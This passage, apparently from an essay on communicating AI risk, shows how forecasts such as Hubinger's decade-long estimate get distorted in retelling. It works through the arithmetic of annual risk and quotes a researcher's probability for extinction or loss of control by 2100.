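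Most of this detail would be lost in retelling. Shendruk, for example, first quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly, then gives the deadline as 2030. If the risk is the same every year, a 10 percent chance over four years means about 23 percent over ten, so the mistake more than doubles the ten-year risk implied by Hubinger's estimate. Longer statements also take more effort than most people will make. In 2023 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a chart for recording many separate views about AI, but the LessWrong member who reproduced Yudkowsky's thread thought it too complex for anything but an occasional survey. In an interview, the researcher could still say "about 15 percent by 2100 for extinction or permanent loss of control, and 30 if I ignore what other people think".
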